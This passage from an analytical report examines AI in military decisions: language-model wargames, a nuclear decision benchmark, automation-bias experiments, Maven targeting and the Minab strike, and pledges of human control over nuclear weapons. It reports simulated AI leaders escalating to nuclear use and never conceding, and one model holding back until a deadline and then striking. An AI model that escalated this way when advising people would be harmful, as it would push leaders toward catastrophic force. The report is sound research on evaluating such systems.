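| Tactical nuclear use (450) | 86 per cent | 79 per cent | 64 per cent |
| Threat of strategic nuclear attack (850) | 64 per cent | 29 per cent | 36 per cent |
| All-out nuclear war (1,000) | 0 per cent | 7 per cent | 14 per cent |

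No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, in any game. Losing models sometimes fought less violently, but the mildest move any model chose was to return to the starting line, which accounted for about 7 per cent of moves. After one side made a nuclear move, even an alert, the other de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

### A deadline without a hurry

Nine of the games had no deadline apart from a general limit of 40 turns. The other 12 had a deadline set by the scenario, and GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in them.

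| GPT-5.2 | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Median of its highest score in each game | 175 | 900 |
| Games in which it reached tactical nuclear use | 17 per cent | 100 per cent |
| Games won against other models | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

GPT-5.2's stated intentions and actions were both restrained in games without a deadline, and its opponents took advantage. When there was a deadline, it could hold back for most of the game and then strike near the end. Payne concludes that safety tests should vary the time frame, because a model that looks restrained under one may be aggressive under another.

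The deadline was set in turns, and on each turn GPT-5.2 went through the same stages of reasoning as in the other games. The deadline changed how soon a losing side would have lost for good, but it did not hurry the model, so this result is not evidence that haste leads to force.

Knowing which turn is the last can lead a player to escalate, even if it has as long to think on that turn as on the first. Suppose a player is behind and cares only about winning. With 20 turns left, holding back gives it a 40 per cent chance of recovering and a nuclear strike gives it a 20 per cent chance of winning, so it holds back. On the last turn, holding back gives it no chance and a strike still gives it 20 per cent, so it strikes. A real leader would also consider the deaths a strike would cause and the retaliation that would come after the point where the game ends.

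The deadline games therefore resemble the situation of a government about to lose a war more than that of a cabinet with too little time to talk. Faster analysis would help such a government only if it also delayed the defeat.

The scenarios also differed between games with and without deadlines. Those without a deadline were about an alliance under strain or a shift in the balance of power, while those with one included a regime fighting for survival and a crisis in which each side feared a first strike. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the rest of the scenario. That would require running the same crisis with and without a deadline.

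GPT-5.2 did not choose either of the two all-out wars in its column. Under the rules, a nuclear move had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of an accident that pushed it between one and three steps up the escalation ladder. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded campaign of tactical strikes in the other. Both choices were already extreme, but accidents turned them into all-out war. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war, on the fourth turn of a game about the fear of a first strike.

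### What the 95 per cent counts

Much of the press coverage focused on one number. Common Dreams' headline, *AI Opted to Use Nuclear Weapons 95% of the Time*, is typical and misleading, because the 95 per cent is a share of games (20 out of 21), not of moves. Only around four in ten of the models' roughly 650 moves were nuclear, even counting alerts.

Payne also uses the 95 per cent figure both for the share of games in which both sides made nuclear signals and for the share with tactical nuclear use. The second count seems to include some threats, because it covers every game in which a side scored 450 or more, and a threat of strategic attack scores 850 even if nobody fires anything. Claude described one such threat as "staying below actual nuclear use". The share of games in which a model used a nuclear weapon may therefore be somewhat lower than 95 per cent, though it was probably still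 high.

### The same model, asked a single question

In a simpler test, GPT-5.2 and seven other models almost never chose to use nuclear force. For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) wrote 151 short scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. In those 76, the model advised a nuclear-armed state and picked one of five responses: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. Each model answered every prompt five times, with the responses in a new random order each time.

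Nuclear use made up less than 2 per cent of each model's answers. Nuclear threats were much more common. Together, threats and use ranged from 8 per cent of answers for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models.

GPT-5.2 reached the level of tactical nuclear use in all of Payne's deadline games, but almost never recommended nuclear use in this benchmark. It had no opponent who could exploit restraint, no running score and no final turn, and many of its scenarios may have been less desperate. Neither result shows how the model would behave in general.

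The answers were also unstable. All five agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts, and on 24 per cent a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Suppose a model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five when somebody asks it a certain question. A staff that asks once has a 20 per cent chance of seeing that recommendation. If the staff asks five times, the chance of seeing it at least once is

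1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67 per cent.

Officers who wanted support for a nuclear threat could probably get it by asking the model again, and the leader might see only the answer they kept. But a more consistent model is not necessarily safer. Gemini was the most consistent of the eight models on escalation, and it also chose nuclear use most often.

Jensen and colleagues added sentences to some prompts, warning that the state's survival was in danger and raising the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike. The added sentences increased the share of nuclear answers by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 points for GPT-5.2 and GLM, but had no significant effect on the other five models.

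The identity of the state mattered more. On average, the models chose a nuclear option in 31 per cent of answers when they advised North Korea, 20 per cent for Pakistan and about 10 per cent for the United States. Some of this may reflect the states' own stated policies, since Pakistan, for example, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. In CSIS's *Asking AI How to Respond to a Foreign Policy Decision*, which tested more general foreign policy choices, eight models instead recommended more escalation for the United States, Britain and France than for China and Russia. An American official therefore could not assume that a model's caution about nuclear weapons extends to other decisions.

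Multiple choice may distort the results a little, because real advice can combine several measures. In a smaller test, Jensen and colleagues let the models reject every option and suggest something else. The models did so in 12 of 64 answers to escalation scenarios. Across all types of scenario they made 40 suggestions, often diplomacy backed by pressure, and only one had a nuclear element. A more serious gap is that no people answered the same questions, so it is unclear whether a group of experts would recommend a nuclear threat more or less often than the models did (8 or 23 per cent of the time).

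### Where the escalation comes from

When a model escalates in a game, the cause could be the model, its instructions or the rules of the game. League and Dawson (2026) ran their own game between two nuclear-armed neighbours, using AI players, and say in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that nobody yet knows what causes the escalation. They want researchers to compare AI players with humans in similar games.

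The rules of Payne's games probably explain much of the models' refusal to concede. The side that made the more escalatory move gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two moves, and a big enough lead won the game. A concession therefore nearly always lost ground. A skilled human player might never concede either, so the refusal is weaker evidence about the models' dispositions than it first appears.

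Instructions also affect how the models behave. Payne described one of the leaders as unpredictable and willing to take risks, and some scenarios warned that an opportunity might not come again. Claude cited this warning as a reason to press on. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), which presents a benchmark of military decisions, acknowledges that its scenario, prompts, country descriptions and list of actions probably had a substantial influence on what the models did.

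Rules and instructions can't fully explain the results, because different models behaved very differently under the same ones. In the alliance scenario, GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling. When Claude played Gemini in the same scenario, the game lasted 16 turns and reached the threat of strategic attack.

Payne suspects that GPT-5.2's restraint comes from training on human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developers adjust the model to produce more of the kind people prefer. In the 2024 tests by Rivera and colleagues, the most escalatory and unpredictable of the five models was the only one without such training, according to a summary by Stanford HAI, a research institute. This is consistent with Payne's explanation, but one model could be unusual for many other reasons.

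Users may be able to reduce this tendency themselves. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) built on the 2024 design and demonstrated two simple, free ways to control how much models escalate, neither of which needs technical knowledge. This is encouraging, but it also means that hawkish users can probably make models more aggressive.

Models do not always escalate more than people. In December 2023, the National Security Institute at George Mason University ran a game about a Taiwan Strait crisis in which a human team and an AI each played the American National Security Council. The institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024) describes the humans as proactive and at times aggressive, and the AI's advice as more reactive and defensive. The AI offered a wide range of recommendations at each turn but ignored important parts of some prompts. The opposing side backed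 down only against the human team.

The outcome of one exercise could easily be chance, but it resembles the games without a deadline in which GPT-5.2 held back and lost. A restrained adviser does not guarantee that a crisis will stay peaceful, because an opponent may see restraint as an opportunity. It would be just as hasty to conclude that aggression works, since the humans in the Taiwan game might have met an opponent who did not back down.

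An essay in War on the Rocks argues that games between models provide data about language models, not about the human behaviour that drives conflict. Leo Keay, whose own simulations use more detailed scenarios, writes for RUSI that abstract contests between models offer limited insight into real escalation. Both objections are right about predicting wars, but they matter less when a government is judging a model as a possible adviser, because it then needs data about the model. Payne said in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) that "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos", but models already advise the people who plan strategy.

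However, the models in these games played leaders rather than advising them. A model that would never choose a concession itself might still include one in a list of options if asked, but the games did not test this.

Armed forces may also use models to play the enemy in exercises. In *Playing the Adversary*, Wolfe (2026) evaluated an AI adversary in a game about a NATO crisis in the Arctic. Wolfe argues that this use has received far less attention than decision support. A model that escalated too readily could teach officers to expect more aggression than a real opponent would show.

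### Ten seconds to identify an aircraft

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) tested how often 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, followed wrong advice. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public in nine countries who were aged 25 or younger and had attended university.

Each participant saw ten pictures of aircraft and had to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether each belonged to their own side or the enemy. They had either ten or seven seconds. In most trials, an AI or a human analyst then gave a recommendation, which was wrong about half the time, and participants could change their answer. They also read that the adviser either had been tested extensively or was still being tested. To measure mistakes, Kahn and colleagues used only the easier pictures, which participants could check against a guide.

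| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to a wrong answer the AI gave, as a share of all counted trials | 3.9 per cent | 9.0 per cent |
| The same, as a share of trials with wrong advice, adjusted for differences between the groups | 8.3 per cent | 18.2 per cent |
| Did not switch when the AI was right, as a share of all counted trials | 44.4 per cent | 45.1 per cent |

The first row understates how common automation bias was, because the AI was right in about half of these trials, where nobody could make the mistake. When the AI was wrong, about one cadet in 12 followed its advice, compared with nearly one in five members of the public.

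Kahn and colleagues treat the last row as algorithm aversion, and conclude that people reject right advice far more often than they accept wrong advice. The result may have a less dramatic explanation, because the count seems to include nearly every trial with AI advice, even those in which the cadet already agreed with the AI. The 236 cadets each saw five easier pictures, and an AI gave advice in four of the nine conditions, so there should have been about 524 such trials, and the count covers 516.

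The AI would have been right in about 258 of those trials, and 229 of them count as rejections. But cadets got 77 per cent of the practice pictures right. At that rate, they would have answered correctly in about 200 of the 258 trials before seeing any advice, and would have had nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues accept that their measure can't fully separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer. These figures therefore don't show that cadets rejected good advice nearly half the time.

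The difference in automation bias is more convincing, though its cause is unclear. Members of the public got only 52 per cent of the practice pictures right, barely better than guessing, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The difference remained after Kahn and colleagues allowed for practice scores, age, sex and attitudes to AI. But they surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and the cadets knew more about AI. Military training may have made the cadets more careful, as Kahn and colleagues suggest, but the difference could also come from three more years of public experience with AI or from the kind of person who applies to West Point.

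The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser had been extensively tested, and it made little difference whether the adviser was an AI or a human. In the experiment, the "tested" adviser was wrong as often as the other one. Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as a sign of well-judged trust, and outside the laboratory it usually would be, because testing tends to find and remove errors. But the same habit would make cadets more vulnerable to a system whose reputation was better than its performance, such as one that did well in peacetime and then failed in a crisis.

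These results and the nuclear benchmark are a poor basis for estimating how often a bad recommendation would lead to a nuclear threat. The cadets could compare each aircraft with a guide, but a president has no similar way to check whether an enemy is bluffing. People may follow advice more readily when they cannot check it, or may distrust it more because the stakes are so high. The experiment also did not ask anyone to shoot. A wrong identification can start accidental escalation, but an officer who believes an aircraft is hostile may still warn it or wait.

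There is less evidence about senior officers, who would be closer to such decisions. Kahn and colleagues cite surveys by Paul Lushenko, one of them with Robert Sparrow, in which military respondents trusted AI in theory but had a "conservative understanding" of how forces should use and oversee it. The surveys measured stated attitudes, and an officer who favours strict oversight in a questionnaire may still approve recommendations quickly when a backlog builds up.

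### Explanations and pauses

Designers could try to get people to check advice more carefully by having the software give its reasons or by making people stop before they accept it. According to a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which Kahn and colleagues cite, the designs that work best get people to question the output and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

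This complicates the hopes of the experts in the Carnegie Endowment (2024) workshop on Taiwan, who wanted the assistant to explain its recommendations. A fluent explanation may satisfy a minister without letting him check whether it is true. If the software showed the satellite photograph behind a claim about a missile launcher, a specialist could at least look for the launcher himself.

Accurate software creates a problem of its own. Lyell and Coiera (2016), whose review Kahn and colleagues also cite, found that people made more automation-bias errors with a system that was consistently very accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose a system is wrong in 10 per cent of cases and a wary operator catches nine errors out of ten. Then 1 per cent of cases end in a mistake. If engineers cut the error rate to 2 per cent, but the operator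 relaxes and catches only four errors out of ten, the figure is

2 per cent × 0.6 = 1.2 per cent.

The better system leads to slightly more mistakes. This is especially dangerous in missile warning, where an operator may go years without seeing a serious error.

One remedy for automation bias is to have people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Kahn and colleagues had every participant identify the aircraft first, then see the advice, and then read a reminder of their own answer before deciding whether to change it. This may have reduced automation bias, but no group saw the AI's answer first, so the experiment couldn't measure the effect. An officer who opens a ranked list of targets sees the AI's advice without first committing to an answer.

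Ministers could follow a similar rule in a crisis, writing down what they think the enemy intends before they read the software's assessment. This would take perhaps five minutes, and a cabinet whose analysts had just saved it an hour would easily have time for it. A missile-warning crew would find this harder, but an officer might still have time to say aloud what he would expect a real attack to look like.

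### A rival whose machines nobody understands

People in a crisis also react to what they believe about the other side's AI. In the 2023 CSIS exercises, which had 29 players, the first responses did not differ significantly between the group that knew how far its rival had adopted AI and the group that did not. In two more rounds, the organisers had the rival escalate whatever the players did. The rival fired missiles at an ally's bases and killed four of the players' military advisers, then launched large conventional attacks on both countries and threatened to use nuclear weapons.

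The two groups did not differ significantly in which part of the rival's military network they wanted to attack, or in how likely they thought nuclear escalation was. They did differ significantly in the last round, when players who did not know about the rival's AI chose stronger conventional strikes, and some argued for "escalating to de-escalate". Those who knew preferred limited strikes that left the rival a way out.

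It would be unwise to rely on that one result. CSIS made at least six comparisons between the groups. If knowledge of the rival's AI had no effect at all, and each comparison had an independent 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one "significant" difference would be

1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 26 per cent.

The results that were not significant are just as uncertain. If ignorance of a rival's AI doubled the share of players who chose a strong response, from 30 to 60 per cent, an exercise with about 15 players in each group would still miss the effect more than half the time. The exercises therefore don't establish that AI has no effect on escalation. They also did not vary speed, so even a much larger version would reveal little about its effect.

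Some players who knew about the rival's AI wanted to attack the part of its network that supported decisions, partly to slow the crisis down and give people on both sides a chance to respond. This could backfire, because a government that loses its command software in the middle of a war may conclude that an attack on its leaders is next. CSIS itself warns that blinding a rival could set off an automated response like the Soviet Dead Hand. Other players proposed gentler measures, such as delaying operations to make time for diplomacy.

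### Time, advice and force in one experiment

Very few studies vary how long people have to decide and then measure how much force they choose. Payne varied the deadlines, but all the players were language models. Kahn and colleagues tested people, but gave all of them only a few seconds and did not ask them to decide whether to use force. Tong Zhao, a researcher at Princeton quoted by Common Dreams, says military planners may have stronger incentives to rely on AI when timelines are very short. If he is right, haste and bad advice would be more dangerous together than either is alone, which is a reason to test them in the same experiment.

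An experiment could test how AI advice and decision time affect the choice to use force by presenting the same crisis to four groups of experienced officials. Two groups would have 15 minutes to decide and two would have three hours, and one group in each pair would receive advice from an AI. The researchers would record whether each person chose force, and whether they used the longer time to question the advice, look for other options or wait. The AI would need to recommend force in some versions and restraint in others, so that the researchers could distinguish reliance on its advice from a preference for force.

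Such an experiment would need about 350 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 40 to 30 per cent in the share who choose force. Four groups would take about 1,400 people, and testing the second version of the advice would take several hundred more. Officials with ten years' experience are hard to recruit in such numbers, so researchers would probably have to start with cadets or junior officers and then check the main results on a smaller group of senior ones.

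## AI in current wars and in nuclear command

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. In the first 24 hours, American forces struck more than 1,000 targets with the help of the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main AI decision-support system for targeting. Journalists, UN investigators and researchers have since learned a good deal about how military staffs used it. Their accounts have no comparison group, and many details come from unnamed officials, but they describe real decisions rather than experiments.

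### From sensor data to a strike order

Maven grew out of a Pentagon project that began in 2017, and its main contractor is the American company Palantir. Before it, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, staff moved information by hand between eight or nine separate systems. Maven puts the whole sequence on one screen:

1. It takes in drone video, satellite and radar images, intercepted signals and documents. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used 179 data sources in 2024.
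2. Image-recognition software draws a yellow box around each possible target.
3. Analysts confirm or correct the software's labels.
4. A map shows the targets together with friendly forces and civilians.
5. An officer selects a target, and the software ranks the weapons that could hit it by distance, fuel and time to strike.
6. The request goes up the chain of command, and after approval the officer sends the order.
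7. Analysts assess the damage from new images.

A language model, so far Anthropic's Claude, lets analysts ask questions in plain language and helps them find patterns across thousands of detections. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) reports that the model also ranks targets by importance and drafts a legal justification for each strike. A lawyer who receives a finished justification may examine it less closely than one who has to write it themselves.

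CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up targeting without making it less rigorous. That depends heavily on the analysts who check the system's object labels, since Military Times reports that Maven identifies objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time.

Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded Project Maven, said his people used to spend 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. If software cut the gathering on a 100-hour job from 97 hours to one, the staff could do the same three hours of analysis and finish in four hours, or they could take the full 100 hours and spend 99 of them on analysis. Maven makes both possible, and commanders choose between them.

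The best-known measure of Maven's effect comes from a series of exercises by the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which ran from simulations to live fire at practice targets, with no enemy trying to hide or shoot back. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that the corps used about 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell from the Iraq war that had drawn on more than 2,000. Kahn and colleagues describe this as a hundredfold cut in the time needed, but Probasco's figures are for staff, so if the small cell only matched the large one, the corps saved labour rather than time.

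Army leaders want to use that saving to make decisions faster. Probasco describes their goal as 1,000 good decisions an hour, counting decisions either to choose a target or to dismiss one. Twenty people sharing the work equally would each have 72 seconds per decision, while a single commander who had to approve every decision would have 3.6 seconds for each.

### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The fullest account, *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), is a Bloomberg story published in the Los Angeles Times. It draws on interviews with officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation.

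The school stood on land that had once been part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard compound. By 2017 it was walled off from the base and had its own entrances, and a satellite image from 2018 shows painted walls, a soccer pitch and play markings. An American analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019, but logged them in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database. That database still listed the site as military in February 2026, when planners entered the site into Maven with other potential targets. Maven's output included it among the recommended targets for the first day.

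Several people have blamed humans rather than AI. Former officials told the news site Semafor that the fault lay with old data supplied by people. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company and has no inside knowledge of the strike, told Military Times that it looked like an attack on given coordinates, not an AI malfunction. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting faults in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

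The officials who spoke to Bloomberg agree that the intelligence was out of date, but say some Central Command staff relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent information. If so, the staff may have shown automation bias even if Palantir is right that its software worked as designed. After the strike, Palantir added a feature that rechecks the intelligence behind a target, and a person familiar with the work said the feature had already caught some anomalies.

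Haste also contributed. The Trump administration had demanded an overwhelming assault, and the officials said this left less time to finalise targets. With Maven, staff spent several minutes on target list work that had taken hours in earlier wars. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and nobody from such a team reviewed the site.

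It isn't clear that another day would have saved the school. An analyst rereading the main database would have found the same wrong entry, because the 2019 warning was somewhere else. Someone assigned to look for civilians might have seen the playground in a recent satellite image within minutes. The officials were unsure whether a civilian-harm review would have raised doubts. More time would have helped only if someone had both the duty to check and access to the right evidence, and the staff cuts had removed most of the people with that duty.

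The Pentagon has been slow to publish its own findings. The officials said in September that the report had been nearly complete for months. In October, Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), an openly partisan article relaying Bloomberg's reporting, said the Pentagon would withhold the report until after 3 November at the earliest. On 23 October, EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) still described the inquiry as unpublished.

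In September, a UN fact-finding mission published a non-binding report that found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The mission said the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence". The duty to verify applies whether or not a machine drew up the target list.

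The public record doesn't show that software chose the school by itself. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (2026) makes this point and cites Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, who said that humans kept the final authority over what to attack and when. The retired general David Petraeus also believes a human made the final decision, according to EconoTimes. Both are probably right, but neither statement includes how long that person looked at the target or what evidence was on the screen.

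### Lavender and the disputed seconds

In Gaza, Israel has used a system called Lavender, which searches large databases of suspected combatants and recommends people as targets. Early reports said that officers had only seconds to review each recommendation, and Israeli personnel gave a figure of about 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think the claim that officers had only seconds was probably wrong. Citing a 2024 newspaper report, they argue that Israel's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence its commanders were willing to accept, which was part of the rules of engagement.

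The two explanations call for different remedies. If commanders accept every target to which the software correctly assigns a 90 per cent chance of being a combatant, about ten in every 100 will not be combatants. An officer who spends an hour on each target but has no evidence beyond what the software used will still approve about ten mistakes. More time would help only if the officer could find new evidence, while a stricter threshold would reduce the errors at any speed. Both explanations could be true, since a commander who accepts more errors has less reason to require long reviews.

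### Faster strikes after the choice of war

In all these cases, leaders had already chosen to fight, and AI helped their forces find and hit targets faster. At Minab, the haste began with the order from political leaders and passed down to the people choosing targets. Pessimists fear the reverse sequence, in which fast analysis hurries leaders into war.

None of the accounts of Maven or Minab described here shows that AI made Washington choose war sooner or led a government to widen the war to new enemies or places. They mostly cover events below the level of the president, so they would be unlikely to show either effect even if it had occurred. Better evidence would be a record of when leaders received each assessment, what they discussed before giving the order, and whether anyone argued for attacking early because the targets were ready.

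AI could have influenced the choice to go to war without speeding it up. According to CSIS, 1,000 targets in a day was ten times what had been possible before Maven. Planners wanted to paralyse Iran's military before it could respond, and in Schelling's model that kind of advantage makes a first strike attractive. A president who believes his forces can do this may find war more appealing, even after months of deliberation. Establishing whether anyone in Washington reasoned this way would require the same missing records.

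The killing of Iran's supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, on the same day raises a similar question, because a chance to hit a leader may be brief. *How AI speeds 'kill chain' in US attacks on Iran* (Akita, 2026) cites a claim that the strike took 11 minutes and 23 seconds from finding the target to completion, and that software did in about 90 minutes an analysis that would have taken 328 people 100 days. Both figures come from a single think tank with links to the United Arab Emirates, and they are suspiciously precise for a secret operation. Even if they are right, they measure the speed of the strike and its preparation, not of the decision to start a war.

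China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, cited AI-directed strikes in Iran as evidence that AI had moved from a supporting role on the battlefield to a key one, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. If leaders in Beijing and Washington both come to believe that the faster side can cripple the other on the first day, each will have more reason to fear waiting in a crisis. The strikes in Iran are a poor test of that belief, because a war between two large powers with similar systems might go very differently.

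### Soldiers who wait

By contrast, Jerae Perez, a US Army sergeant first class, argues in an essay for the Modern War Institute that too much information makes leaders hesitate. He describes a platoon leader whose drone feed shows an empty line of trees while his digital map marks the same trees as a likely enemy position. His headquarters wants a report, and an artillery team is waiting for permission to fire. The platoon leader waits because the sources conflict and all of them look reliable.

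In a second essay for the Modern War Institute, Perez describes leaders who wait even when the situation is clear. The target is certain and the leader on the ground has authority to act, but his superiors are watching the same video and sending him messages. He holds back "to see if anyone stops him", and the chance passes. Perez attributes the delay to being watched, which adds the risk that a decision will look bad to the risk that it will fail.

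These essays are professional opinion. Perez's scenes are illustrations, and he doesn't measure how long anyone waited. He currently works in recruiting and speaks for himself, so his view may not be common among officers who command in battle. But his two explanations fit the drift-diffusion model well. Conflicting feeds make the evidence less clear, and superiors who are watching make the leader more cautious. Either change would slow his decision.

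His account is also compatible with what happened at Central Command, where Maven combined many sources into one target list before anyone had to choose. Perez's platoon leader has to reconcile the sources himself, under fire. The same army could therefore produce target lists in minutes while its platoons hesitate.

The hesitation Perez describes lasts seconds or minutes in a battle that has already begun, and he regards it as a danger that the army should remove, so it should not be counted as restraint. He wants training in which the video feeds fail, headquarters that pass on less data, and commanders who state in advance which decisions need no confirmation. If the army took his advice, much of the waiting would disappear. A cabinet might also hesitate over conflicting reports, but nothing in the essays tests that.

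### What is automatic in nuclear warning

AI has so far had a much more limited role in nuclear command. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes American early warning as a semi-automated system in which machines detect and track possible launches, while human operators interpret the data and assess the threat.

Most planned uses of AI are meant to improve the quality of missile warnings. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is a missile. Other software might compare the heat of a suspected launch with records of earlier ones, or look for odd readings that suggest a broken sensor. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit wants to combine satellite, radar and other intelligence to find connections that analysts miss.

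The three kinds of check would catch different mistakes. Comparing heat signatures might have shown that sunlight caused Petrov's alarm in 1983, but it would not have caught the 1979 error, in which a training tape imitated real missile data. Software that correctly identifies a missile cannot determine from its speed and heat whether it is part of an attack or a test. Agahi says people need to know the political and military situation to judge that.

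Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, say that nuclear uses of AI are "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis and office work, though work continues in areas such as protecting nuclear command networks from hackers. This gives governments some time to agree on rules. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) argues that armed forces absorb new technology slowly, so an agreement made now would not become obsolete within months.

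### What governments have promised

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Scharre and Depp call this a valuable first step but say much work remains. The agreement was a political statement by two leaders, one of whom has since left office. Perry World House notes that governments readily reject the idea of a machine that launches nuclear weapons by itself but have not formally committed to renouncing it. Singer cites the US defence law for 2025, which calls for a human in the loop.

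On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly passed the resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) by 118 votes to nine, with 44 abstentions. Its central demand, printed in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), is that states maintain "human control and oversight" over nuclear command systems, including those with AI, until nuclear weapons no longer exist.

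General Assembly resolutions of this kind are not binding. Mennesson and Harjani (2026) report in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* that all the nuclear-weapon states abstained or voted against this one. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the United States and Russia both voted no, and links the American vote to a wider opposition to global rules on AI. A vote against the resolution therefore does not prove that a government wants machines to launch its missiles.

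Governments have said more in 2026 but agreed on little.

| Date | Event | Result for human control |
|---|---|---|
| May | Review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | No agreed outcome on anything |
| September | American and Chinese experts propose limits on AI near nuclear systems | No official endorsement |
| October | India speaks at the UN | States that humans should take the decision to use nuclear weapons |
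| November | Leaders of the United States, China and Russia meet in Shenzhen | A promise of dialogue on nuclear risks |
| December | 75 states meet under the treaty banning nuclear weapons | A call for full human control, with the nuclear-armed states absent |

The Shenzhen summit had looked the most promising. Pravda.Ru's *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI*, citing the South China Morning Post, reported that the three countries were seeking an agreement on human control. Cole (2026), in *Winners and Losers From Trump, Xi and Putin's Summit*, and Daily Sabah's *Trump, Xi, Putin end historic trilateral with 'peace declaration'* both report that the declaration of 19 November contains a pledge to "engage in dialogue on reducing nuclear risks", but neither mentions a commitment on AI. ETV Bharat's *అణ్వాయుధాలు ఏఐ నియంత్రణలో వద్దు* (2026) describes the call by the 75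 states to keep nuclear weapons out of AI control, but none of those states has nuclear weapons.

The September proposals were more specific. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution argued that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai proposed a hotline for incidents involving AI and a shared definition of "meaningful human control", because two governments could otherwise use the same term for very different arrangements.

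### A human with two minutes

A promise of human control, even if kept perfectly, does not set how long the human has to decide. Suppose three presidents pledge that only a person may order a nuclear launch, and all three keep the pledge. The first has missiles in submarines and will not retaliate until he is certain of an attack, so he can take days. The second has missiles in silos that he must launch before enemy warheads arrive, and has eight minutes to decide. The third also starts with eight minutes, but his staff spend six of them checking the alarm and connecting the call, which leaves him two minutes to accept the one recommended option or think of another.

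The pledge determines who gives the order, but the time available depends on how far away the missiles are, how soon sensors detect them, how long it takes to check the warning, and whether the country's own weapons could survive if the president waited. By Sankaran's figures, a missile may arrive in only eight minutes, and everything else has to happen within that time. Faster checks could give the third president more time, and a rival's new missiles could reduce it again, even if everyone kept their promises about human control.

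The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that governments must turn the broad principle of human authority into operational safeguards for it to have any effect. Some safeguards would directly add time before a launch. India has long called for de-alerting, which means keeping weapons in a state that prevents immediate launch, for example by storing warheads apart from missiles. If missiles need six hours of preparation, a president cannot launch them in two minutes, even if software recommends it. Inspectors could also check stored warheads more easily than the code in a command system.

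A weakness of de-alerting is that, in a crisis, each side might hurry to put its warheads back before the other did, much as Europe's governments hurried to mobilise in 1914. De-alerting works best for states that also have some forces that could survive a first strike, because they do not need to finish before a rival does.

Governments could instead write time into the definition that Jiang wants, for instance by requiring that a leader see evidence from two independent sensors and have at least ten minutes to consider it. Few would accept such a rule now. A state that publishes a minimum time also tells its enemies how long they have to destroy its missiles, so a government that depends on launching quickly could not safely adopt one.
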